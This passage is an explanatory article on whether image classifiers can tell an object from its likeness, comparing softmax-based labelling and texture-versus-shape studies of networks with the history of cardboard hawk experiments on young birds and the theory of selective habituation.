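# Image Classifiers and Cardboard Predators: Can Networks Tell an Object from Its Likeness?

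## What does it mean for a classifier to be fooled by a cardboard predator?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives each label on a fixed list a score. A common criticism is that classifiers mistake likenesses, such as pictures, cutouts, toys and statues, for the things they resemble. If someone cuts the outline of a hawk from cardboard, lays it among the cups on a kitchen table and photographs it, critics say a classifier will label the photograph "hawk", although anyone in the kitchen can see that it is cardboard. They often compare the program to young birds, which are said to flee from a cardboard hawk moved overhead. In the critics' view, both make this mistake because they respond to surface appearance, whatever the setting.

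Whether "hawk" is a mistake depends on what question the label answers, and that depends on how a classifier arrives at a label.

### From an image to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A photograph at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to each sum, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one number for each label, called its score.

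Scores can be of any size, so a final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all the results. Take a classifier with only three labels, and suppose the photograph from the kitchen gets a score of 6 for hawk, 3 for goose and 0 for cup:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Divided by the total (424.51) |
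|---|---|---|---|
| hawk | 6 | 403.43 | 0.950 |
| goose | 3 | 20.09 | 0.047 |
| cup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The program outputs "hawk" with a probability of 0.950. This number measures how much higher "hawk" scored than "goose" and "cup", not the chance that a hawk is on the table. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 1, −2 and −5 would give exactly the same three probabilities. "Hawk" would still get 0.950 if all three labels fitted the image badly, provided it led the other two by the same margins.

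The network's middle layers may well respond to the card's flatness or cut edges, but the network can't output that information because none of its three labels is "picture of a hawk". At most, the score for "hawk" drops a little, and a blurred photograph of a living hawk could produce the same drop.

Real classifiers have longer lists of labels with the same gap. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) tested eight classifiers on pictures that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. All eight choose among the 1,000 labels of ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs for training and testing classifiers. That list has no plain "hawk". Its nearest entries are birds of prey such as kite and bald eagle, so anyone testing a cardboard hawk would have to pool several labels, much as the duck-rabbit study averaged the responses for all the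 labels for each animal.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make each training photograph's label more probable. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. In the example, the penalty is 0.05 if the cardboard hawk is labeled "hawk", which barely changes the weights, and 6.05 if it is labeled "cup", which changes them a good deal. A network therefore learns whatever notion of "hawk" the people who built the dataset applied, including whether a cardboard one counts.

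### Is "hawk" an error?

If someone holds up the photograph and asks "what does this show?", "a hawk" is a fair answer. People often describe paintings and toys this way. But the same answer is wrong if the question is "is a hawk here?", which is what a person guarding hens needs to know. A person sorting photographs is usually asking the first question.

ImageNet's labels mostly describe what an image shows, though nobody seems to have planned this carefully. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) quotes the instruction given to the original annotators: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." That rule still allows photographs of toys and statues. The annotators saw images that a search had returned and confirmed or rejected the label that went with the search.

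The gap became a practical problem when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. Their seven annotators kept running into the question "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" The team decided that a toy, drawing or sculpture keeps the name of the object it represents and gets an extra mark, "rendition". A woollen cucumber is therefore labelled as both cucumber and wool, and marked as a rendition. The triceratops class had to be handled this way because every image in it is a likeness.

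By that standard, a cardboard hawk counts as a hawk, with the added information that it is a likeness. A classifier trained on the original labels never receives that information. Photographs of toy hawks and real hawks have the same label, so the training penalty is lowest when the classifier gives both the same answer.

Some test sets explicitly reward a classifier for giving a likeness the name of the object it depicts. ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced, consists of 30,000 likenesses from 200 ImageNet classes, each labelled with the object's name. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists the search terms used to collect them, including "origami", "plush objects", "sculptures" and "toys". A classifier earns a point by giving an origami animal the animal's name. This is a reasonable goal, since people recognise line drawings about as easily as photographs,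 and a program that cannot do so is missing something. But the better a network does on this test, the more reason there is to expect that it would also call a recognisable cardboard hawk a hawk, if "hawk" were among its labels, and critics count that as a failure.

Other datasets keep the two questions separate. In Open Images, a large image collection, annotators drew boxes around objects and could mark a box as a "depiction". *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that 5.45% of training boxes have this mark. The labelling instructions in *OpenLex3D* (2025) put the true names of a cat figurine in one field and "cat", the thing it depicts, in another. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), biologists checked ImageNet's animal photographs and recorded separately whether the label matched the animal shown and whether the animal was an illustration, sculpture or other representation. Some datasets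 merge the questions on purpose. In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025), a collection of brain recordings, a doll's face and a cartoon cat's face both count as faces. The distinction is easy enough to record, but ImageNet's builders did not record it, and their labels became the standard.

If "hawk" is the wrong label for the cardboard, the right answer is something like "none of these". A plain softmax cannot give that answer, because its probabilities add up to 1 for every image. Some ImageNet images already call for it. Volkov and colleagues found no object from the list in 3.8% of the validation images, roughly 1,900 of them, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Even people find it hard to establish that no label applies. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test set drawn from the images with no listed object, gave annotators five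 kinds of evidence per image, brought in a third annotator when two disagreed, and dropped the image if the three could not agree.

### How much of the problem is the answer sheet?

Perhaps the fault lies with the list of labels rather than the network. The psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) make a version of this argument in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They point out that people distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A rubber duck looks like a duck, but nobody mistakes it for one. Classifiers "are not permitted to make this distinction", because they must pick whichever label fits best.

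Their experiments put people in the classifier's position. They took 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel", and asked volunteers to choose a label for each pattern from the same 48. Nine in ten volunteers agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. They could presumably tell that the blob wasn't a real bagel, but they had no way to say so. The evidence is limited, because chance agreement with 48 options is only about 2%, and the patterns were not likenesses in the way a cutout is. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that a system can't distinguish two things when the available answers didn't let it report the difference.

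The opposing view is that a longer list would not help. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, argue that standard feedforward networks, in which information runs once from image to label, "lack any concept of an object". They favour a physical test, in which an object is whatever comes along when someone grasps part of it and pulls. Pulling on the cutout on the kitchen table would move a thin sheet of card. A network that maps single still images to labels has no experience of pulling on objects, and it cannot use what an earlier frame revealed, such as the cutout's edge seen from the side.

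These positions predict different results when a system can label an object and its likeness differently, so experiments can decide between them. One early result falls between their predictions. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) tested whether CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, could pick the correct description from two options, one of a real object and one of something that looks like it. CLIP's best accuracy was 81%.

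### Three claims in one

The story of the hawk on the table bundles together claims that can be true or false separately.

- The shape claim: networks recognise objects by their surface shape, above all the outline. It would be refuted if, on images whose shape and texture point to different labels, networks mostly chose the label that fits the texture.
- The context claim: networks ignore context, which here means everything in or around the image other than the object. It would be refuted if moving the same cutout, unchanged, from a picture of the sky to a picture of a kitchen regularly changed the label or shifted its probability by a large amount.
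- The likeness claim: networks do not separate a thing from its likeness. It would be refuted if a system with a way to give either answer reliably sorted real objects from likenesses, including kinds of object it had no practice in sorting, and with backgrounds matched so that the setting could not give the answer away.

The shape claim matters to the kitchen example because a plain brown silhouette has only a hawk's outline, while a cutout with a photograph printed on it also shows feathers. If networks rely mainly on texture, the printed hawk should fool them and the plain one should not, which would cast doubt on the comparison with birds that flee a bare silhouette.

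The context claim and the likeness claim are easy to confuse. Suppose the kitchen changes the scores in the earlier example to 4 for hawk, 1 for goose and 5 for cup. The softmax now gives "cup" 0.721 and "hawk" 0.265, so the program no longer reports a hawk. Because the kitchen caused this change, a living hawk perched on the same table could get the same scores, and the new answer doesn't show that the program can tell cardboard from a real bird. Testing the two claims separately takes at least four photographs, of a real hawk and a cardboard one, each in the sky and in a kitchen. The context claim fails if the answer changes with the place, while the likeness claim fails only if the answer changes with the material.

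A plain classifier's labels cannot show whether the likeness claim is true or false, because no label marks the difference between an object and its likeness. To test the claim, researchers have to let a model choose between written descriptions, as in the CLIP test, or examine its embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image before it produces a label.

### Where the comparison comes from

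Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows a classifier cardboard predators in different settings. It is also unclear who first compared classifiers to frightened young birds. The closest comparison in the technical literature is in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), which likens patterns that fool networks to the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings that stun its predators. The eyespots work on many observers and against many backgrounds, so the analogy is close to the critics' point about surface and setting, but it does not test that point.

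The bird half of the comparison rests on experiments with actual cardboard, but the evidence about networks comes from other objects and other likenesses, so any conclusion about a cardboard hawk is an inference. Volkov and colleagues marked some ImageNet validation images as renditions. Among images with a single correct label, 410 had that mark and no other. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, gave the object's name for 87% of them, against 92% for single-label images overall. The weakest of the conventionally trained classifiers did so for 79% of the renditions. So a classifier will probably give a detailed likeness the name of the thing. The evidence that it would do the same for a bare cutout is weaker, for two reasons. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so as many as 50 of the 410 may be triceratopses, which the networks could only have learned from likenesses.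 Toys and sculptures also have far more surface detail than a flat piece of brown card.

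## Do chicks flee from a cardboard hawk?

WFIU's *Duck Panic*, a short public radio feature, gives the popular version of the story. Someone moves a cardboard silhouette, with wings at the sides and a long projection at one end, over newly hatched chicks. When the projection points forward, the shape looks like a goose with an outstretched neck and the chicks do nothing, but when it trails behind, the shape looks like a long-tailed hawk and they peep in alarm. Ducklings and goslings supposedly do the same, which would mean all three hatch with some idea of what a hawk looks like.

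The cardboard hawk experiment is real, but its clearest result came from young turkeys. Later experimenters did not find the same behaviour in chickens, ducks or geese, although two studies found a difference in heart rate. Chicks do react to things moving overhead without having to learn to. The best-supported cues are size, speed and rapid approach, none of which is unique to hawks.

### The 1937 experiments

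Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), ran the experiment in the spring of 1937, while Tinbergen was staying with Lorenz in the Austrian village of Altenberg. They were following up an observation by the German ornithologist Oskar Heinroth that domestic chickens were most alarmed by birds with short necks and long tails. Hawks have short necks for their size, while geese have long ones.

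The historian Burkhardt (2008) describes in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* how the two men strung a rope between two tall trees and pulled cardboard dummies along it, at different speeds and in both directions. The birds underneath were greylag geese, turkeys and several kinds of duck, all raised by hand, and made up nearly all the young fowl that Lorenz had that spring.

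The turkeys gave alarm calls much more readily when the dummy had a short neck. Lorenz and Tinbergen could get both results from a single crude dummy with its wings set towards one end. The turkeys were alarmed when it moved with the short end in front, most of all when it moved slowly, and calmer when the long end was in front. The dummy had the same size, area and colour in both directions, so at equal speeds only the order of the parts differed.

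The trick works only if the bird treats the leading end as the head. In *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, a review of how chicks perceive movement, Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022) point out that most animals travel head first, so the direction of travel shows which end is the front. Chicks with no visual experience also prefer objects that move along their long axis. A young bird could therefore plausibly see the same dummy as two different animals, depending on which end leads.

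Lorenz reported in 1939 that shape mattered only to the turkeys at Altenberg. The other species stared at the dummy, called and walked off to cover whatever its shape, and he thought that slow movement was enough to trigger this response. Nice and ter Pelkwyk (1941), in *Enemy Recognition by the Song Sparrow*, summarised the early work and also concluded that form was less important to the geese and ducklings than to the turkeys. They added that the young greylags began to react only at about eight weeks old. They also reported some support for the shape effect outside turkeys, from Krätzig's experiments with young rock ptarmigans, a kind of grouse. These birds took fright at a dummy with its short end forward and largely ignored the same dummy when it was reversed.

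Tinbergen's own account was much broader. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) wrote that "many birds" escape from passing birds of prey because of a type of movement and one feature of shape, the short neck. He wrote that any bird or dummy with a short neck would set off the escape, whatever its colour or the shape of its wings and tail. His drawing of the dummies marks each one that worked with a plus sign, but the caption does not name the species that he and Lorenz had tested. In his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*, he applied the claim to young ducks, geese and gallinaceous birds, the group that includes chickens and turkeys, though he allowed that the short neck was one cue "among others".

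Lorenz and Tinbergen drew different conclusions from the same spring's work. Their published reports do little to resolve the disagreement because, as Burkhardt notes, they never wrote the experiment up in full. Standards were looser then. In 1949 a colleague heard them discuss how often one must see an animal do something before saying that the species does it. Lorenz said he always waited for five sightings, but Tinbergen laughed and told him that he, Lorenz, had often made do with one.

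### Sign stimuli

Tinbergen saw the short neck as one example of a general theory. He held that only a few parts of any situation set off an innate response, and that the animal ignores the rest even if its senses detect it. He called the effective parts sign stimuli.

Tinbergen's best evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring the male turns red on the throat and belly, claims a territory, builds a nest and drives other males away. Tinbergen and his colleagues made two sets of models, each ranging from dead sticklebacks to very rough shapes. One set was red underneath, and the other was silver like a female or a male out of season.

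The experimenters put the models into more than 20 occupied territories, one at a time and in irregular order. The owners attacked the red models much more intensely. In another test, the experimenters replaced the owner of a territory with a model. A neighbouring male normally moves in as soon as the owner is gone, but a red model held him back for some time, while a silver one had scarcely any effect. Females followed a red model but not a silver one. Accuracy mattered little, since a lifelike fish without red had almost no effect and a crude red one had a large effect. One male, raised alone and tested before he had seen any other stickleback, responded the same way, so he could not have learned the response from other fish.

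Tinbergen found a parallel in the ornithologist David Lack's work on English robins. A robin that holds a territory will attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which has a spotted brown breast.

These experiments show animals responding to a likeness that hardly resembles the real thing, but they don't show animals responding "whatever the setting", as the comparison with image classifiers requires. A male stickleback attacks a red belly inside his own territory and flees from it outside. His response also depends on posture. The same model provoked a fight when the experimenters held it head down, the position of a threatening male, and courtship when they held it head up.

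Experience can also change which likenesses an animal responds to. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid, a freshwater fish, that grew up in isolation and would court something as simple as a silvery ball. Males raised normally never courted a model, however accurate. Tinbergen concluded that conditioning had altered the mechanism behind courtship. Experience may also have affected the hawk experiment, because the turkeys at Altenberg had presumably seen other birds fly over before anyone tested them.

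### Attempts to repeat the result

Three American psychologists, Jerry Hirsch, R. H. Lindley and E. C. Tolman, tested the idea in 1955 on white Leghorn chickens, a common laboratory and farm breed. They found no sign that the hawk shape frightened the birds more, and called Tinbergen's hypothesis "untenable under controlled laboratory conditions". Tinbergen replied that species usually behave differently in the same situation, so a test on one cannot disprove a finding about another. He added that domesticated birds often behave quite unlike their wild ancestors. Lorenz compared the psychologists to someone who hears that wild hamsters have dark pigment in their fur and tries to refute this by examining white laboratory rats.

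Burkhardt considers this reply entirely valid, and it is valid as a defence of the turkey result. But it does not support the popular version, which is about chickens. It also fits poorly with Tinbergen's statement about gallinaceous birds, which had not excluded chickens.

In 1960 M. McNiven's controlled replication with ducklings also failed to reproduce the effect. By then, evidence from turkeys and some grouse supported the idea that a short neck triggers fleeing, but evidence from the two kinds of young bird most often mentioned in accounts of the experiment contradicted it.

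The more damaging tests again used turkeys. Wolfgang Schleidt, a student of Lorenz, flew dummies over free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys, and reported the work in German in *Über die Auslösung der Flucht vor Raubvögeln bei Truthühnern* (Schleidt, 1961). The birds took fright at every shape, and their fear declined as the trials went on. According to Burkhardt's summary, the turkeys responded to the speed of the shapes and not to the shapes themselves. In a second experiment that year, Schleidt used five bronze turkeys that had been raised in windowless rooms and had never seen anything fly. If an inborn picture of a hawk caused the fear, these birds should have singled out the hawk shape at once. Schleidt concluded that their behaviour fitted an explanation based on experience. The sample was small, but the experiment tested for an inborn response more directly than any on birds raised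 outdoors.

Two later studies suggest the opposite, though they used a different measure. In *Naive Ducklings Show Different Cardiac Response To Hawk Than To Goose Models*, Mueller and Parker (1980) recorded the heart rates of 20 mallard ducklings with a small transducer. The ducklings had lived in a brooder and travelled to the laboratory in opaque containers, so they had never seen birds overhead. Each saw a silhouette pass over in one configuration, hawk or goose, on one day and in the other on the next. In 14 of the 20, heart rate varied more when the hawk passed than when the goose did.

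Mueller and Parker report that such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. If each duckling were equally likely to react more to either shape, at least 14 of 20 would react more to the hawk about 6 times in 100, so the count alone does not justify their figure. Their result presumably depends on how much each duckling's reactions to the two shapes differed.

In 1982 Elizabeth Moore and Helmut Mueller found the same pattern in domestic chicks that had no relevant experience. The chicks' heart rates varied more under the hawk, but they did not flee or show any other obvious fear. This is the best evidence for the popular story about chickens. Young birds may well have a slight inborn sensitivity to the difference between the two configurations, but if so, it is too weak to produce the panic in the story on its own.

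### Selective habituation

That something else could be habituation, the fading of a response to something met repeatedly without consequence. Schleidt's explanation, selective habituation, accounts for a fear of hawks in birds that hatch with no picture of one:

1. A young bird is at first alarmed by almost anything that moves overhead.
2. Each time a particular kind of object passes and nothing happens, the bird's alarm at that kind of object weakens a little.
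3. Harmless birds such as geese and ducks pass often, so the alarm at their shape soon fades. Hawks are rare, so the alarm at theirs hardly fades at all.
4. An experimenter then flies both shapes over the bird and sees more fear of the hawk.

Suppose that a chick's alarm starts at 100 for every shape and drops by a tenth each time that shape passes. After 20 geese and two hawks, its alarm is about 12 for a goose and 81 for a hawk. The chick now fears the hawk nearly seven times as much as the goose, although it first feared them equally and has learned only that hawks are unusual.

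Unlike an inborn response to short necks, this idea predicts that a bird that has never seen anything fly should fear both shapes equally. It also predicts that a bird that has often seen hawks pass harmlessly, but has never seen a goose, should fear the goose more. Schleidt's indoor turkeys fit the first prediction, but the ducklings' heart rates do not, unless there is also a small inborn difference in how birds respond to the two shapes.

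Researchers have directly observed this fear fading in other birds. Nice and ter Pelkwyk showed a stuffed owl to a song sparrow they had raised by hand, and it gave fewer and fewer alarm notes per minute over the 15 minutes. They also describe earlier work with a tame hooded crow and hand-raised jackdaws, which were very frightened of a stuffed owl and a stuffed hawk at first but gradually became indifferent when the objects stayed in the cage. In 1899, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found no instinctive fear of cats in chicks, but he saw them develop a general fear of unfamiliar moving objects over their first month.

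Selective habituation does not explain why only the turkeys at Altenberg distinguished the shapes, since the goslings and ducklings lived there too and presumably saw much the same birds overhead. Perhaps species differ in how finely they distinguish between things they have seen. Nobody seems to have tested this on the original mix of species.

Hébert, Versace and Vallortigara (2019) report in *Inexperienced preys know when to flee or to freeze in front of a threat* that other researchers contradicted the short-neck report several times and that Tinbergen himself came to accept selective habituation as the explanation. Fifty years after the indoor turkeys, Schleidt, Shalter and Moura-Neto (2011), in *The hawk/goose story*, treated the experiment as a standard case of selective habituation. They related it to exposure therapy, in which people with phobias face what they fear until the fear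 subsides.

The original picture has nevertheless lasted longer than the original explanation. Burkhardt found Tinbergen's silhouettes on the covers of two animal behaviour textbooks from the 1960s, both published after Schleidt's experiments. Aubrey Manning, who wrote one of them, knew and cited Schleidt's work but still concluded that wild birds have an inborn mechanism for reacting to birds of prey, with a short neck and relative speed among its triggers. S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, promoted hawk silhouettes as window stickers to stop songbirds flying into the glass. People still buy them, though Burkhardt reports that there is no evidence they work. Selective habituation is a reason to doubt that they would, since a sticker never moves and the birds around a house see it every day.

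### Size and speed

If shape is a weak cue, it makes sense to hold it constant and vary other features. Evans, Macedonia and Marler (1993), in *Effects of apparent size and speed on the response of chickens*, did this with male chickens, which give a special alarm call for danger from the air but also give it for harmless objects. The experimenters mounted a video monitor above the birds and played animations of a raptor-shaped image.

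The first experiment varied the apparent size of the image, measured as the angle it took up at the bird's eye, from 1 to 8 degrees. Images larger than 4 degrees drew more alarm calls than smaller ones. The chickens' silent reactions, such as crouching and staring upwards, also grew stronger with image size. A hawk with a wingspan of one metre takes up 4 degrees at about 14 metres, and a piece of cardboard 30 centimetres across does so at a little over 4 metres. A small dummy on a low rope can therefore look as big as a large bird higher up.

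The second experiment varied the image's speed, measured in its own lengths per second, a unit that does not depend on how far away the object is. Speeds ranged from 1.875 lengths per second, typical of soaring raptors, to 30, close to the highest speed on record. Images moving faster than 7.5 lengths per second drew significantly more alarm calls, and silent reactions increased slightly.

A rule based on two thresholds like these needs very little visual processing. That could suit the jungle fowl from which chickens descend, since a bird in thick vegetation has little time to react. Evans and colleagues used only one shape, so their results show how much the reaction changes when the shape stays the same, but not that shape is irrelevant.

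Other researchers have also found that chickens and blue tits are more afraid of large raptor silhouettes than of small ones. *Untrained birds' ability to recognise predators with changed body size and colouration* (2021) reports their interpretation that the birds probably took larger silhouettes to be closer, because the silhouettes did not represent any identifiable species.

The finding on speed is harder to reconcile with the early reports. Lorenz thought slow movement was alarming, and the turkeys at Altenberg reacted most when the dummy moved slowly. Evans and colleagues also found that speed mattered, but their birds called more at higher speeds. They tested a different species, used adult males instead of young birds, and showed animations instead of dummies. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

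A cardboard or plywood hawk doesn't always provoke a strong reaction. Rokavec and Zupan Šemrov (2020), in *Psychological and Physiological Stress in Hens With Bone Damage*, pulled a brown plywood hawk, 41 by 22.4 centimetres, along a string above adult hens. The hens became more alert, but how often they froze or tried to escape did not clearly change. The hawk covered 340 centimetres in three seconds, or about three to five of its own lengths per second, depending on which dimension is taken as its length. That is slower than the speed at which the male chickens called more. The study was about bone health and had no comparison shape, so it cannot show whether the hawk outline had any effect.

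### Chicks that had never seen anything move overhead

Hébert and colleagues avoided the problem of past experience by controlling everything their chicks saw. They hatched domestic chicks in darkness and housed each one alone, with an artificial object hanging at eye level so that it could form an attachment as it would to its mother. Nothing had ever moved above them before the tests began on their fourth day of life.

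Each chick could walk around a black rectangular arena with a monitor overhead. A display played when the chick walked under the monitor, up to six times, with at least two minutes between showings to prevent habituation. An infrared camera under the floor tracked the chick's speed, which the researchers compared with its speed in the second before each display. Each chick saw only one kind of display. The analysis included the 181 chicks, out of 218, that left the starting area.

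There were four displays, all on a white background:

- Looming: a black disc grew from 1 to 45 degrees of visual angle in one second, like something diving at the chick.
- Sweeping: a 4-degree black disc crossed the screen in 3.5 seconds, at 7.1 of its own lengths per second, like a bird cruising past in the distance.
- Receding: the looming display ran backwards, so the disc shrank from 45 degrees to 1 in one second.
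- Dimming: a disc stayed at 45 degrees while its shade of grey changed, so that the overall brightness matched the looming display from moment to moment.

The receding disc and the dimming display are controls. The receding disc goes through the same sizes as the looming one, just as quickly, so if chicks run from anything large, or from any rapid change in size, they should run from both. A black disc also darkens the screen as it grows, and the dimming display darkens the screen in the same way without showing anything growing.

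The table gives the change in speed for each group. The number in brackets is the effect size r, which is zero when there is no consistent change and negative when the chicks slow down. By a common rule of thumb, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

| Experiment | Display | Chicks | During the display | In the second after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looming | 31 | faster (0.472) | faster (0.401) |
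| 1 | sweeping | 33 | slower (−0.543) | slower (−0.721) |
| 2 | looming | 27 | faster (0.448) | no clear change (0.180) |
| 2 | receding | 31 | no clear change (−0.225) | slower (−0.370) |
| 3 | looming | 30 | faster (0.382) | no clear change (0.002) |
| 3 | dimming | 29 | slower (−0.693) | slower (−0.745) |

The looming disc made the chicks speed up in all three experiments, and no other display did. The looming group also differed clearly from the others in direct comparisons, with effect sizes of 0.526 against the sweeping disc, 0.327 against the receding one and 0.525 against the dimming one. In the first experiment, chicks that had seen the sweeping disc were still moving less than the looming group over the next 30 seconds. In the other two experiments, the groups no longer differed during that period.

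The escape began no later than about half a second into the display, when the disc covered roughly 24 degrees. The paper gives this time as 0.520 milliseconds, but the unit must be seconds, because a disc that grows steadily from 1 to 45 degrees in one second reaches 24 degrees after 0.52 seconds.

Hébert and colleagues conclude that chicks don't need to learn how to choose a suitable defence. They run from an immediate attack and slow down to avoid notice when the danger is distant. The evidence for running is strong, because it appeared in three separate groups and the controls rule out the obvious alternatives. But the chicks slowed even more for the dimming disc, which stayed in one place and looked nothing like a distant bird, so they may slow down in response to many strange changes overhead.

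Downward movement alone does not make chicks flee. In *A spontaneous gravity prior* (2023), newly hatched chicks strongly preferred a stimulus that accelerated downwards to a blank screen. A chick runs from an object only if the object expands rapidly in its view, as it would on a collision course.

### Which cues the evidence supports

Rapid expansion is the best-supported trigger for flight. It works on chicks with no relevant experience, and with a plain disc that has no wings, neck or tail. There is good evidence that size and speed trigger alarm calls in adult male chickens. Familiarity also matters, since several species lose their fear of a likeness that stays around and does nothing.

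Movement is a powerful cue, but some birds take alarm without it. Nice and ter Pelkwyk found that song sparrows reacted more strongly to moving objects than to still ones, but a stuffed owl on a stand also alarmed them. The crow and jackdaws in the earlier work feared even plaster heads, painted or plain white, when the heads faced them, and were much less disturbed when the heads faced away. These findings don't involve chicks or flat outlines seen from below. A cardboard hawk lying still on a kitchen table would give a chick neither the expansion nor the movement that the experiments used.

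The short neck comes last. It affected how young turkeys and ptarmigans behaved in the 1930s, and it affected the heart rates of inexperienced ducklings and chicks. Schleidt's experiments with indoor turkeys are the main reason to think that the behavioural difference came from experience. A cardboard hawk moved overhead can alarm a young bird, but so can cardboard of other shapes. If a chick that runs from a growing black disc has mistaken it for a hawk, the mistake does not depend on a hawk's outline.

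## Do networks recognise objects by shape or by texture?

A leopard-print sofa has the outline of furniture and the markings of a big cat. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, ran a photograph of one through CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. CaffeNet labelled it class 290, which is "jaguar" in the usual numbering of ImageNet's labels. If networks recognised objects mainly by their outlines, the label should have been some kind of sofa.

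Khurshudov also tried several commercial recognition services and reported that none of them correctly identified the same sofa turned on its side. He attributed the mistakes to the sofa's spots. Jaguars have large rosettes with a black spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes and cheetahs have plain spots, so a network can tell the three cats apart by their coats without learning anything about the rest of the body. A cat's outline also changes with every pose, while its spots stay the same. ImageNet has too few leopard-print sofas for this strategy to cause many errors. The explanation is plausible, but a single sofa cannot show how often networks rely on texture rather than shape.

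### Wrong textures, glass animals and silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the idea more thoroughly on AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns and combine the results over larger areas in later layers.

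The researchers showed the networks images of objects whose usual surface was missing or wrong. In the table, an answer counts as correct if the network's five most probable labels included the name of the depicted shape.

| Images | Number | VGG-19 correct | AlexNet correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 | not tested |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 | 0 |
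| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Silhouettes with the parts scrambled | 6 | 5 | not tested |
| Silhouettes with saw-tooth edges | 6 | 0 | not tested |

The silhouettes in the first row included a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4, so for most images it matched neither. The network's top three labels for an aeroplane filled with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

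VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training photographs, since sofas come in almost any fabric, whereas leopards vary little in fur but a lot in outline. If so, the network would probably rely less on outline to recognise a hawk than to recognise a hammer.

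People easily recognise what the glass figurines depict, but neither network ranked the right name first for any of them. VGG-19's top answer was "web site" for a glass goose and "oxygen mask" for a glass otter, and many of its other answers were kitchenware such as "water jug". Its top five answers included the right name for a shark and a grand piano, but it missed five other glass pianos. The two networks usually failed to detect the likeness, rather than mistaking it for the real thing.

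They did no better with outline drawings. "Envelope" was among the top five labels for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin black marks on white. The networks tested in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* were all perfect on full-colour images, but some struggled with the complete contours of the same images, and all did far worse than people when the contours were fragmentary.

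The networks did much better with solid black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right name in its top five for 13 of the 20 man-made objects and 7 of the 20 animals. Every image was a black figure on a white ground, so the networks could only have told them apart by contour, and must use shape to some extent. But colour mattered too. The total fell from 20 to 7 when the figures were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white, where a red cannon was labelled "fire engine".

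Some of the mistakes suggested what kind of shape the networks were using. One silhouette showed a simplified bear with mostly straight edges, and VGG-19's top labels for it included "warplane". A warplane's overall shape is nothing like a bear's, but its contour also consists of straight edges and short curves.

Baker and colleagues followed this up with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one version of each, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-tooth edge. People who saw the images for one second recognised 23% of the scrambled silhouettes and 92% of the saw-toothed ones. VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five guesses for five of the six scrambled silhouettes and none of the saw-toothed ones.

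The researchers concluded that these networks use local edges, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, but have no access to global shape, meaning how the parts fit together. They based this on only six images. Scrambling also cut the average probability of the right label by more than half, so the arrangement of the parts may have made some difference.

### The cue-conflict test

Silhouettes and outlines look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, and a network might fail on them for that reason alone. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to avoid this problem by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another in a more natural-looking image. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. In one example, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network,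 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

The test covers 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Four networks had already classified all of these correctly. The researchers combined them into 1,280 images and excluded 80 from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories.

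The result is a number called shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network classifies 300 such images. It gives 60 of them the label that fits the shape, 140 the label that fits the texture, and 100 some other label. Shape bias leaves out those last 100, so the network's shape bias is 60 / (60 + 140) = 0.30, or 30%.

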